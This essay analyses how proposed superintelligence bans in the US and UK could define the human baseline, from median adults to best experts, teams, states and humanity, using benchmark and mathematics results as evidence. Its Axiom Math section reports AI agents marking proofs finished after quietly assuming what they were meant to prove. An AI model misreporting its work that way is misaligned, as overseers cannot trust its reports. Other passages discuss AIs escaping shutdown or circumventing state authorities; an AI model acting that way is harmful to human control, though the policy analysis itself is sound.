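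The answer depends heavily on which humans set the baseline. If "human" means the median of all adults, the models of late 2026 almost certainly match humans across a broad range of tasks, and probably across most tasks that involve only a computer. If it means the median adult with the relevant skill, credible experts could testify on either side. If it means parity with a well-educated adult in all ten domains, the published scores fall far short, though they come from a model more than a year old.

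### Does this confuse AGI with superintelligence?

On the all-adults reading, a ban could eliminate products already on sale as well as stop new versions of them. Sanders and Casar would have a new federal agency "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence", which would then start with models that people already use at work.

An obvious objection is that such a law confuses AGI with superintelligence, and some of the best evidence for this comes from Sanders. On the day he announced the bill, he described superintelligence in a post quoted by Axios as "an artificial mind smarter than any human". That is roughly level 5 on DeepMind's scale, while the summary's wording, "match or exceed human cognitive performance", could describe level 2. Someone who supported the ban because of the post might be surprised by what the bill, as summarized, would prohibit.

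The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry and a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, objected to the proposal on other grounds in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but thought that a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into "superhuman AI" was too broad and would leave the United States behind. He also complained that the proposal focused too much on hypothetical risks and too little on current ones, and that it was "naive about the complexities in benchmarking". The last complaint applies directly to the human baseline, because the same test results give GPT-5 a score of 57% or close to zero, depending on how one averages them.

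Del Schlangen comes closer in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), but the argument is based on the bill's list of precursor characteristics. It would still apply if the sponsors raised the human baseline to the best expert alive.

Some people think critics make the opposite mistake and set the bar for AGI too high. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, then criticised Marcus, arguing that several of the ten requirements for AGI in one of his bets look more like superintelligence. If specialists can't agree on where AGI ends, a jury is unlikely to do better with a statute that lacks percentiles like DeepMind's.

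### The case for an early line

Supporters of a ban can reply that they want the line to come early. Casar has said the aim is never to reach "machines that go beyond humans' ability to shut them down" (quoted in Shalev, 2026). The bill's precursor list is further evidence that its sponsors meant to act before superintelligence exists.

The reply is strongest if the step from AGI to superintelligence could be short. Genewein and colleagues think superintelligence might emerge from large numbers of AIs working together. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. For every copy of an AI that developers can run today, they could then run more copies than there are people. Genewein and colleagues also discuss bottlenecks that could slow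 this down, and don't predict that it will happen.

AI could shorten the step further by speeding up its own development. As Reason reports, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. A legislature that waited for AI to outperform every human might have very little time to act.

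Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) for preventing the development of AGI as well as superintelligence. He defines "full" AGI as a system that autonomously performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. That threshold is lower than superintelligence but still far above the abilities of the median adult.

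In the Lords debate, Lord Hunt offered a precedent for legislating early, which he credited to Baroness Harding. The Warnock committee proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days (Hansard). This precedent supports settling a rule before the technology arrives, but it is a poor one for a median-human baseline. The 14-day limit was far enough ahead of the science that it stopped no existing work. A median-human baseline is more like a one-day limit, which would have stopped some work immediately and which the scientists would have fought.

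The early-line argument therefore supports a threshold well below superintelligence, but not one that current systems have already passed. If every leading model is over the threshold, a regulator can't use it to pick out a new model that is more dangerous than the rest. A legislature that wants to stop AGI could say so and define it, so that voters would at least know what they were being asked to support.

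A law could also draw an early line without using the median human. Marcus recommended wording by Aguirre to Sanders and Casar that would let developers continue with narrow tools, and with systems significantly below the current frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. Developers could build systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing a capable independent authority that they could control those systems. This approach compares new AI with existing AI, so nobody has to decide which adults to test, but the law would need to specify the date of the "current frontier".

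## Should the test be the best individual experts?

Experts are the obvious alternative to the median human, and some descriptions of advanced AI refer to them. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written to help policymakers plan, includes a future in which AI "outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". But "expert humans" is nearly as vague as "humans", because it could mean ordinary qualified people or the best in the world.

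### Typical experts, best experts and all-rounders

A typical-expert baseline is the performance of the median practitioner in each field, such as the median radiologist or tax lawyer. A best-expert baseline is higher, because the AI has to beat the best radiologist at radiology and the best tax lawyer at tax law. Bostrom's 1998 definition uses a best-expert baseline, the "best human brains in practically every field". So does the *Statement on Superintelligence*, if "all humans" means each person individually.

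Another option, which could be called an all-rounder baseline, requires the AI to be better overall than any one person. Sanders's phrase "an artificial mind smarter than any human" fits this reading. Nobody leads in every field, so this baseline is much weaker than the best-expert baseline, though it sounds as demanding. The world's best radiologist is probably a poor tax lawyer, so an AI could be better than her overall while still reading scans less well than she does. It could surpass every living person in this way and still be worse than the best expert in every field.

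Comparing an AI with each individual person is the same test as comparing it with the best expert in each domain only if the law requires the AI to beat everyone at every task. If a bill says "most domains", the two tests are very different. With ten domains, the individual test would require an AI to beat each person in at least six, but the six could differ from person to person.

Anthony Aguirre notes in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* that no human has expert-level ability across all fields. He compares such ability to the combined intelligence of large collections of top experts. A best-expert baseline is therefore a composite of many people, and a court would need evidence about each of them.

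### How good is the best?

"The best" also depends on how many people are counted. Suppose ability in some field follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, and measure it in standard deviations from the mean. If n people are drawn at random, the expected ability of the best is

E(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of people below x. The table gives some values, along with the equivalent on a scale like that of IQ, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

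| People counted | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | On an IQ-type scale |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 113 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 138 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 158 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 | 196 |

The best of a hundred accountants would score well below the best of ten thousand. The exact count matters less for very large groups, since doubling the world's population would raise the expected top score by only about 0.1 standard deviations. A drafter needs to say whether "the best" means the best in a test panel, a country or the world, but doesn't need an exact count of the people in that group.

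The same mathematics shows how weak the all-rounder baseline is. Suppose a law compares average scores over ten fields, and let r be the correlation between a person's abilities in any two of them. The best average among 8 billion people is then about

6.4 × √((1 + 9r) / 10)

standard deviations above the mean. If abilities are unrelated (r = 0), this comes to 2.0. An AI slightly above that level in every field would have a higher average than anyone alive, although about 170 million people would beat it in any given field. Abilities do tend to go together, and with r = 0.3 the figure rises to 3.9. Even then, some 400,000 people would beat the AI in each field.

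Skill may not follow the bell curve. People who become surgeons are not a random sample of humanity, and training changes them further. On some tests, thousands of people get full marks, so there is no single best scorer. In some fields, a few people may produce far more than the rest. If each standard deviation doubled a researcher's output, the best of 10,000 would produce about 14 times as much as the median, and the best of 8 billion about 85 times as much.

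A test panel will rarely include the best person in a profession. A random panel of 24 from a profession of 10,000 has a 0.24% chance of including that person. Careful recruitment improves the odds, but the best people are often busy, expensive or unknown. Luck can also inflate the baseline, because the highest score on one attempt may belong to someone who had a good day.

### TasteVal

AI research is one field where testers have recently compared AI with specialists under the same conditions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of what researchers call taste, the ability to choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Its eight tasks included selecting data to train a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts.

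In each task the contestant, human or AI, described experiments in words. A separate AI, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results, so the contestant's programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each contestant could use one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, for 40 hours within an overall limit of 120 hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, though the AI coder did their programming. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

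The main measure is a ratio of computing time. If the best expert took 40 chip-hours to reach a score and an AI took 20, the AI's ratio is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average ratio of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. GPT-6 Astra had a ratio of 1.6, but its interval ran from 0.77 to 3.02, so it may not have been ahead of the best expert. The ratio among leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

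Opus 5.5 had a much smaller lead in the quality of its final results. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1, it averaged 1.14. This measure has doubled only about every 15 months.

The experts kept some advantages. The strongest expert began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions by novelty and found no newly invented components in them or in the experts' submissions.

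If the legal baseline were a typical expert, a prosecutor trying to show that Opus 5.5 exceeds human performance at AI research could use these results as good evidence for this part of the job. The experts made 24 attempts, an average of three per task. If they were a fair sample of their profession, the best of three attempts would be at about the 80th percentile. Opus 5.5's average run was more efficient than that best attempt.

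The results would prove much less against a best-expert baseline. If researchers' ability follows a bell curve, the best of 10,000 would be three standard deviations above the best of three. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best person on each task, so their baseline has the right form, but they chose from very few people.

The defence would have other objections. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, although comparing everyone on the other seven barely changes its ratio. The 2.3 is also partly indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and then converted the result into human terms using a factor that varies up to ninefold between tasks. They keep the tasks secret so that developers can't train on them, which means the defence's experts could not examine the tasks unless the court ordered disclosure. The defence would also quote the 1.14 rather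 than the prosecutor's 2.3.

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problems to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing that skill by having models judge which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. But a test scored by agreement with experts can't show that an AI has surpassed them, because a model with better judgement would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

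Even a perfect result on both tests would cover only one profession. A ban on AI that outperforms the best experts in "most domains" would need similar evidence for most other domains.

### Margins based on the gap between experts

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has tried to specify how far beyond the best expert a superintelligence would have to be. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (April 2025) set out a series of milestones, and the project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) revised them.

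| Milestone | April 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does AI-research coding 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, with 30 copies per human researcher | The main coding milestone is now an "automated coder", which can replace the company's whole coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the best researcher's job 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many copies | Has research taste equal to the top human researcher's and can fully automate AI research |
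| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between best and median, counted in doublings | The same, counted in standard deviations |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | No such milestone | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best professional by twice the gap between best and median, at every cognitive task | The same, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

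A margin based on the gap between the best and the median person has an advantage over a fixed number of points because it adjusts to how much people differ. If the best translator is only slightly better than the median one, the AI needs to be only slightly better than the best. It has to exceed the best person by much more in a field where that person is far ahead of the median.

The April wording would cause trouble in a statute, though, because Kokotajlo and Lifland explain "2x" for the researcher milestone in two ways, as "2 doublings more" and as a gap twice as large, measured in doublings. Suppose the top researcher is worth eight median ones, a gap of three doublings. The AI would then have to be five doublings above the top researcher (32 times as good) under the first explanation, and six doublings above (64 times as good) under the second.

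The December version removes this ambiguity for the researcher milestone with an equation:

s(AI) − s(top) = 2 × (s(top) − s(median))

Each s is a number of standard deviations from the median, so the AI has to be three times as far above the median as the best human is. This also triples the effect of the number of people counted. The AI needs to be about 7.5 standard deviations above the median if the best human is chosen from 100 people, 11.6 if chosen from 10,000, and 19 if chosen from 8 billion.

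The AI Futures Project addresses this problem in its definition of superintelligence by defining the median professional as the median if everyone who took the SATs, the American college admission tests, had trained for the job. This stops the bar from moving with the size of each profession, but nobody can observe that median.

Finding the AI's own position is harder still. The project imagines drawing unlimited people from the process that produced the real population, such as from "parallel Earths", and calculating the AI's percentile among them. On a bell curve, about one person in 10³⁰ would be 11.6 standard deviations above the median. This method may work in a forecasting model, but no witness could testify to the result.

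A legislature could use a simpler version of the idea and measure the lead in actual test scores, but it would need tests with no maximum score. For example, if the median professional scores 60 out of 100 and the best scores 85, requiring a system to beat the best by twice that gap would set the threshold at 135. No system could score that high, so none would ever be illegal.

### What a best-expert line would let through

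The best-expert baseline fits what many people mean by superintelligence, and it would leave AGI legal. A company could still sell a system as good as the median professional at every job. For supporters who also want to stop AGI, such as Aguirre, this is a defect.

A line near this level has some support. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan pauses development at top-expert-dominating AI, which matches the best experts without greatly exceeding them.

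Mitchell Porter, commenting on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, thinks a limit at top-expert level would already be too late. He argues that people would lose control of millions of AIs at that level however closely governments regulated them, and that superintelligence would follow within a few years. A reply, apparently from the plan's team, estimated a chance of around 10% that a secret project would reach top-expert level undetected before 2040, and about 50% that the deal would collapse or badly degrade by then. These estimates address cheating more than Porter's worry about the AIs the deal would allow. His worry is the harder one for a best-expert baseline, because comparing an AI with one person at a time doesn't account for how many copies a developer can run.

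A ban that applied only to systems superior in most domains would also not cover a superhuman coder that was useless at medicine and law. Yet Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that such a coder would speed up AI software progress about fivefold, and that superintelligence would follow in about a year. They warn that these numbers rest heavily on intuition, and the December model has a slower median.

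TasteVal gives some support to the faster estimate. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured rate of improvement into the AI Futures Model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, since their tasks are small and easy to score compared with research at a leading company. But if it is even roughly right, it strengthens the case for drawing the legal line early.

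A drafter could keep the best expert as the baseline but shorten the list of fields, so that beating the best people in any one of AI research, hacking or virology would be enough. That would cover the superhuman coder once it could also do the rest of a researcher's job. Finding the best person would still be difficult, and may be hardest in hacking, where some of the leading candidates work for intelligence agencies or are criminals.

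## Should the test be teams, firms or states?

One reason to use a collective baseline, which compares AI with people working together, is that organisations do most of the world's difficult cognitive work. No single person could perform every procedure a hospital offers or design every part of a smartphone. An AI that beat the best surgeon at surgery and the best chip designer at chip design might still be less capable than the institutions that employ them. Another reason is that organisations would have to restrain a dangerous system. The company that built it would try to switch it off, and if that failed, the police, the intelligence services or the army would have to intervene.

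If the test lets people work as a team, it should also let copies of the AI work together, and the law would have to say so. A ban that compared one copy of an AI with a firm of 5,000 people would miss a developer who ran 5,000 copies.

### Are corporations already superintelligent?

In 1998 Bostrom said that companies did not count as intellects. His 2014 book included groups by distinguishing speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, summarises the distinction. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best at tasks that divide into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that is beyond humans in practice, much as human work is beyond other animals.

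Bostrom used a different baseline for collective superintelligence, which has to vastly outperform any existing group, as well as any individual, across many very general domains. Without that condition, large companies might already qualify.

Some people think human institutions are already superintelligent. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* argues more cautiously that institutions may be examples of superhuman intelligence that people have built and tried to control, since groups routinely do cognitive work that none of their members could do alone. A ban on *artificial* superintelligence wouldn't cover a company like Walmart, but the distinction gets harder to apply as companies replace staff with AI. If three people direct 3,000 AI agents, a court would have to decide whether the "system" is one agent, all of them or the whole company.

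AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* argues that corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense. They gain breadth by splitting big jobs into human-sized pieces. They don't gain comparable speed, since no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. They also don't think more deeply than their members. For example, ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity.

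A reader of that article objected that many ordinary minds, if organised cleverly enough, might work like one greater mind. This is possible in principle, but companies often fall well short of it. A commenter on the AI Impacts article pointed out that a company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive, because outsiders had known for years that the company was making a mistake. A grandmaster won't find similar mistakes in a good chess program's play.

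The reply seems right to me for existing companies. It matters for drafting because a law that uses a firm as its baseline mostly tests breadth and volume of work. Under such a law, an AI that was worse than Toyota at running factories could stay legal even if it had scientific insights that no company could match.

### How much do people gain from working together?

AI Impacts surveyed experiments that compared groups with individuals. Groups usually did better, but larger groups did not always beat smaller ones. In a 1952 study of games like twenty questions, pairs and groups of four both outperformed individuals, but the groups of four did no better than the pairs. A 2015 study of detecting deception found that people who had worked together before outperformed newly formed groups. A regulator who used a panel of strangers as the baseline might therefore set a lower bar than one who used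 an established team.

Anita Woolley and colleagues reported the best-known result in 2010, from two studies of 699 people in groups of two to five. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, negotiated over scarce resources and played draughts against a computer. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, which the researchers attributed to a "collective intelligence" factor. This factor depended more on how well members coordinated than on their average or highest individual intelligence.

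Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta challenged this in 2017, finding in three studies of 312 people that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. A 2021 meta-analysis of 1,356 groups by Christoph Riedl and colleagues again supported a general factor and found that how groups collaborated mattered more than members' skill. A statute could specify a team fairly well by its members' ability if Bates and Gupta are right, but Riedl and colleagues' findings imply that two teams with identical qualifications could produce quite different baselines.

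Mathematics offers a direct comparison between AI and human teams. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT in March 2025, in which about forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours to answer 23 questions from FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. Participants could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI. The winning team got $1,000.

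OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22% of the problems, more than the average team, which solved 19%. But the eight teams combined solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved.

Together, the eight teams solved 35% of the problems. If each team had an independent 19% chance on every problem, together they would have solved about 81% (1 − 0.81⁸), but they tended to solve the same ones. No team had experts in all four advanced subjects, and Epoch AI thought more time might have helped people substantially.

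By September 2026, AI had far exceeded these scores. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised version of Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest set. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* had reported a score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro. The human and AI percentages are not directly comparable, because the human teams worked on easier tiers and, according to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI later revised the benchmark to fix errors in 42% of the original problems. Still, Astra would almost certainly beat any of the 2025 teams under the competition's rules. The result is much weaker evidence of how it would compare with forty specialists who had a month.

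### An AI team and its human counterpart

On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is roughly 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs.

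机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a Chinese account of the project, describes how engineers coordinated the agents and mathematicians dealt with the main obstacles. The project began with a plan of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. Agents claimed tasks, broke up theorems, wrote proofs and reviewed each other's work. Early on, they kept marking tasks as finished after quietly assuming things they were supposed to prove, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines. On 13 October the whole team completed only one milestone task, so Axiom divided the remaining problems into smaller pieces.

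The agents also found a gap in a published argument from 1986. Axiom consulted two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and Solomon's work from the 1970s supplied the key idea for getting around the gap. The agents then used that idea to construct and prove a new result. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors. People and AI worked together, so their success doesn't show what the agents could have done unsupervised.

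A team that did the same kind of work is a fairer comparator for those 24 days than the mathematicians who spent decades discovering the original proof, because Axiom mostly had to translate and repair it. Gonthier, Asperti and 13 co-authors report, in *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem*, a six-year effort to formalise one early part of the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem.

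Even that team worked with older software and smaller libraries of checked mathematics. Axiom could build on existing projects, including about 1.2 million lines of code from an earlier attempt at the classification. The best comparison would be with Axiom's own 31 contributors, working with the same libraries and the same access to Lyons and Solomon but without the agents, because any difference in results would then be due to the agents.

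Nobody has run that trial, and it might never finish if someone did. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), one participant thought it would be "hopeless" to have humans formalise the classification because the proof is so long.

### How team size, time and budget move the threshold

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the choice of human team. Gonthier's team of 15 people worked for six years, or at most 90 person-years, on a theorem whose original proof filled 255 pages. At the same rate per page, the 15,000-page classification would take about 5,300 person-years. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, since some of the 15 probably worked part-time and today's tools are better.

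Let W be the total work in person-years, n the number of people, and s the share of the work that has to happen in sequence, because each step depends on the one before. The time needed is

T = W × (s + (1 − s) / n)

The table compares T with Axiom's 24 days, first for work that divides perfectly and then for work that is 1% indivisible.

| Human team | Time if s = 0 | Axiom's speed advantage | Time if s = 1% | Axiom's speed advantage |
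|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people | 353 years | 5,400 times | 402 years | 6,100 times |
| 31 people | 171 years | 2,600 times | 222 years | 3,400 times |
| 1,000 people | 5.3 years | 81 times | 58 years | 890 times |
| 10,000 people | 190 days | 8 times | 53 years | 810 times |
| 80,000 people | 24 days | None | 53 years | 810 times |

Suppose a law required AI to work ten times as fast as the human team, a margin similar to the one Genewein and colleagues use. If the work can be divided perfectly among people, Axiom's project passes easily against a team of 1,000 and fails against a team of 10,000. If 1% of the work has to be done in sequence, the project passes against a team of any size.

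Nobody knows the right value of s. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that in a separate Chinese project to formalise parts of the classification, the longest chain of dependent statements had 458 levels. At a week per level, that chain alone would take nearly nine years. People can shorten the wait by assuming an earlier result and proving it later, so the true share may be well below 1%. But a court would have to settle on a value for s before it could say how well 10,000 hypothetical mathematicians would have done.

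A budget limit changes the result again. If a person-year costs $150,000, human labor for the job would cost about $800 million, so a $1 million budget would cover roughly 0.1% of it. A drafter who writes only "a team of experts" or "a large firm" leaves all of these choices to the court.

### The state as a comparator

The British bill compares AI with a real state rather than an imaginary team. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Alex Sobel's bill, defines the "relevant human authorities" as the armed forces, the Government, the intelligence services and police forces. Under the draft, an AI is a superintelligence if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective those authorities.

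This fits the danger Sobel described to Parliament. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes his warning of "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, similarly argued that a technology no one can control would strip all states of sovereignty. It makes sense to measure an AI against the state if the fear is that the state could not stop it.

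However, the difficulty of the test depends heavily on the verb. Neutralising the armed forces would take extraordinary power, while ordinary criminals circumvent the police every day. It is also unclear whether an AI must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. The plural normally includes the singular in British statutes, so a single police force might be enough. The difficulty of the test would then depend mostly on the requirement of serious damage to national security.

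A narrow cyber system could probably meet the test. The draft's definition of an AI system requires only that it adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, with no mention of general ability. A program that could only break into computers might shut down the electricity grid while evading the intelligence services. The developer's lawyers would point out that the draft separately lists cyberattack capability as a "precursor skill", a sign that superintelligence is near, and argue that hacking alone therefore can't count as superintelligence. But the main definition doesn't exclude systems that can only hack, so prosecutors would have the stronger argument.

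A prosecution might not depend on the choice of human baseline, because the draft already counts work designed to materially improve a precursor skill as facilitating the development of superintelligence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The main definition also does not require the AI to act independently, although the definitions of the precursor skills do. A hacking tool fully controlled by a hostile government could therefore qualify as superintelligence.

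The same definition would set a different threshold in other countries. ControlAI is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans, and a system too weak to defeat Britain's intelligence services might defeat those of a country with 400,000 people. A treaty would have to base its threshold on either its weakest or its strongest member. The weakest is the safer choice, but it would make the legality of an AI anywhere in the world depend on one small country's defences.

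The threshold would also move whenever those defences changed, as it would under the draft treaty. The British draft would require ministers to prepare plans for a dangerous AI within six months and to test them in exercises at least every six months, which should raise the threshold. Cutting the cyber-defence budget would lower it.

The exercises might at least provide some evidence of what an AI could do against a prepared state. Using that evidence in a trial would be awkward, because prosecutors would have to reveal the intelligence services' weaknesses to show how the AI could defeat them. The draft allows inspectors to test AI systems in secret and ministers to release only general conclusions. That protects the state's secrets, but a developer facing life imprisonment would want to see the test.

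## Should the test be humanity as a whole?

The largest possible team is everyone alive. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, interviewed on the podcast Clearer Thinking, described superintelligence as AI that would be better at every cognitive task "than any human, likely every human combined". This description contains two baselines, each person separately and all people working together. Bourgon's "likely" suggests that he sees beating the second as a probable consequence of superintelligence, not as part of the definition.

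### Each person, or everyone together?

The phrase "all humans" can mean each human or humanity as a group. Similarly, "all the passengers can fit in the lift" may be true of each passenger but false of the whole group. With verbs of comparison, though, people usually mean individuals, so a runner who outran all her rivals outran each of them. A court that gave the phrase its ordinary meaning would therefore probably require an AI to beat each person, which for any one task means beating the best person at it. A defendant would argue for the collective reading because it sets a higher bar, and any serious ambiguity would help the defence.

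| Definition | Wording or measure | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (1998) | "the best human brains" in practically every field | Each person |
| Sanders's post announcing the ban | "smarter than any human" | Each person |
| Level 5 on DeepMind's scale | The top of a scale of percentiles | Each person, because percentiles rank individuals |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | "all humans" | Either, but more naturally each person |
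| Bostrom's collective superintelligence | Vastly outperforms any existing group | Everyone together, if humanity counts as a group |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | People together, but far fewer than everyone |
| Bourgon on Clearer Thinking | "any human, likely every human combined" | Each person, and probably everyone together |
| Sanders and Casar, second test | "the disempowerment of humanity" | Everyone together, as an opponent |

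The American bills' other phrase, "human cognitive performance", more naturally describes what a person can do than what the species can do.

A court that chose the collective reading would have to decide how eight billion people would cooperate. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated chess player, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet, so a crowd that votes can do worse than one person. If the law instead assumes perfect coordination, humanity can never do worse than its best member, since everyone else could stand aside, but nobody has ever seen how a perfectly coordinated humanity performs.

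### Definitions that refer to civilisation

Anthony Aguirre comes close to proposing civilisation as the baseline when he writes in *Keep the Future Human* that superintelligent systems "could supplant not individuals but companies, nations, or our civilization as a whole".

He was describing what such systems might do, and the sentence would make a poor statutory test. The "or" joins three thresholds that are far apart, since an AI that could replace a small company might be hopeless at running a country. Supplanting people is also different from outperforming them. Supermarkets can replace cashiers with self-checkout machines that are no better at the job if the machines are cheaper. Aguirre himself warns of AI as a "faster, smarter, cheaper alternative to people", and being cheaper could be enough for AI to supplant them.

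Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues describe superintelligence as "substantially smarter than humans", which could mean smarter than individual humans. The book's prediction implies a comparison with humanity as a whole, because an AI that caused extinction would have to overcome humanity's combined efforts to survive.

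The case for a civilisation-level baseline is that it matches what many supporters of a ban fear most. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the other large risks from AI, such as economic disruption or wide-scale cyberattacks. They consider an AI able to "permanently disempower humanity" more dangerous because nobody could reverse the result. This baseline would also leave almost every useful system legal.

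### The Riemann hypothesis

We can't test all eight billion people, but mathematicians keep a good record of the problems no one has managed to solve. An AI that solves a famous open problem has surpassed humanity in one narrow sense.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, was the most famous of these problems. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the hypothesis, all the zeros lie on a single line, apart from a family that mathematicians already understood. If so, the number of primes below x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √x.

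On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, 17 million lines of Lean code, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The volunteers who maintain Lean's main library certified the proof a day later in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the theorem exactly matched the library's existing statement of the hypothesis, and ran the proof through several independently written checkers. Michael Rubinstein (2026) reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he had checked all 175,187 files and found no errors. He also confirmed the proof of a broader version of the hypothesis.

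A court would rarely get such clear evidence that a task had been done, but it is much harder to say what the proof implies about humanity. Every new theorem goes beyond what humanity had proved before. When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, after everyone else had failed for more than 350 years, nobody concluded that he had outperformed the human race.

A long-open problem is evidence only that the effort people actually made was not enough to solve it. Suppose the equivalent of 20 mathematicians had worked full-time on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. That would come to about 3,300 person-years, which 100,000 mathematicians working on nothing else could match in 12 days. They might still miss the crucial idea, but humanity has never tried anything like this, so the record sets only a lower limit on what everyone together could do.

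People working without AI may not have been far behind. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a proof without AI, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he had shared his work with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the 940-page manuscript is, by Masullo's own account, far from ready and has a number of problems. If he or someone else repairs it, the AI will have beaten unaided humanity by a few months or years on a problem that had been open for 167 years.

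Choosing problems that people have failed to solve also favours the machine. A fair test would include things that people do easily and AI does badly. Williams raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but "struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast".

### The matrix multiplication exponent

OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication is in some ways better evidence, because people had made steady progress on the problem for decades. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the usual method takes about n³ operations. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969, and that researchers had reached 2.371 by 2024. Many of them expected the minimum to be 2.

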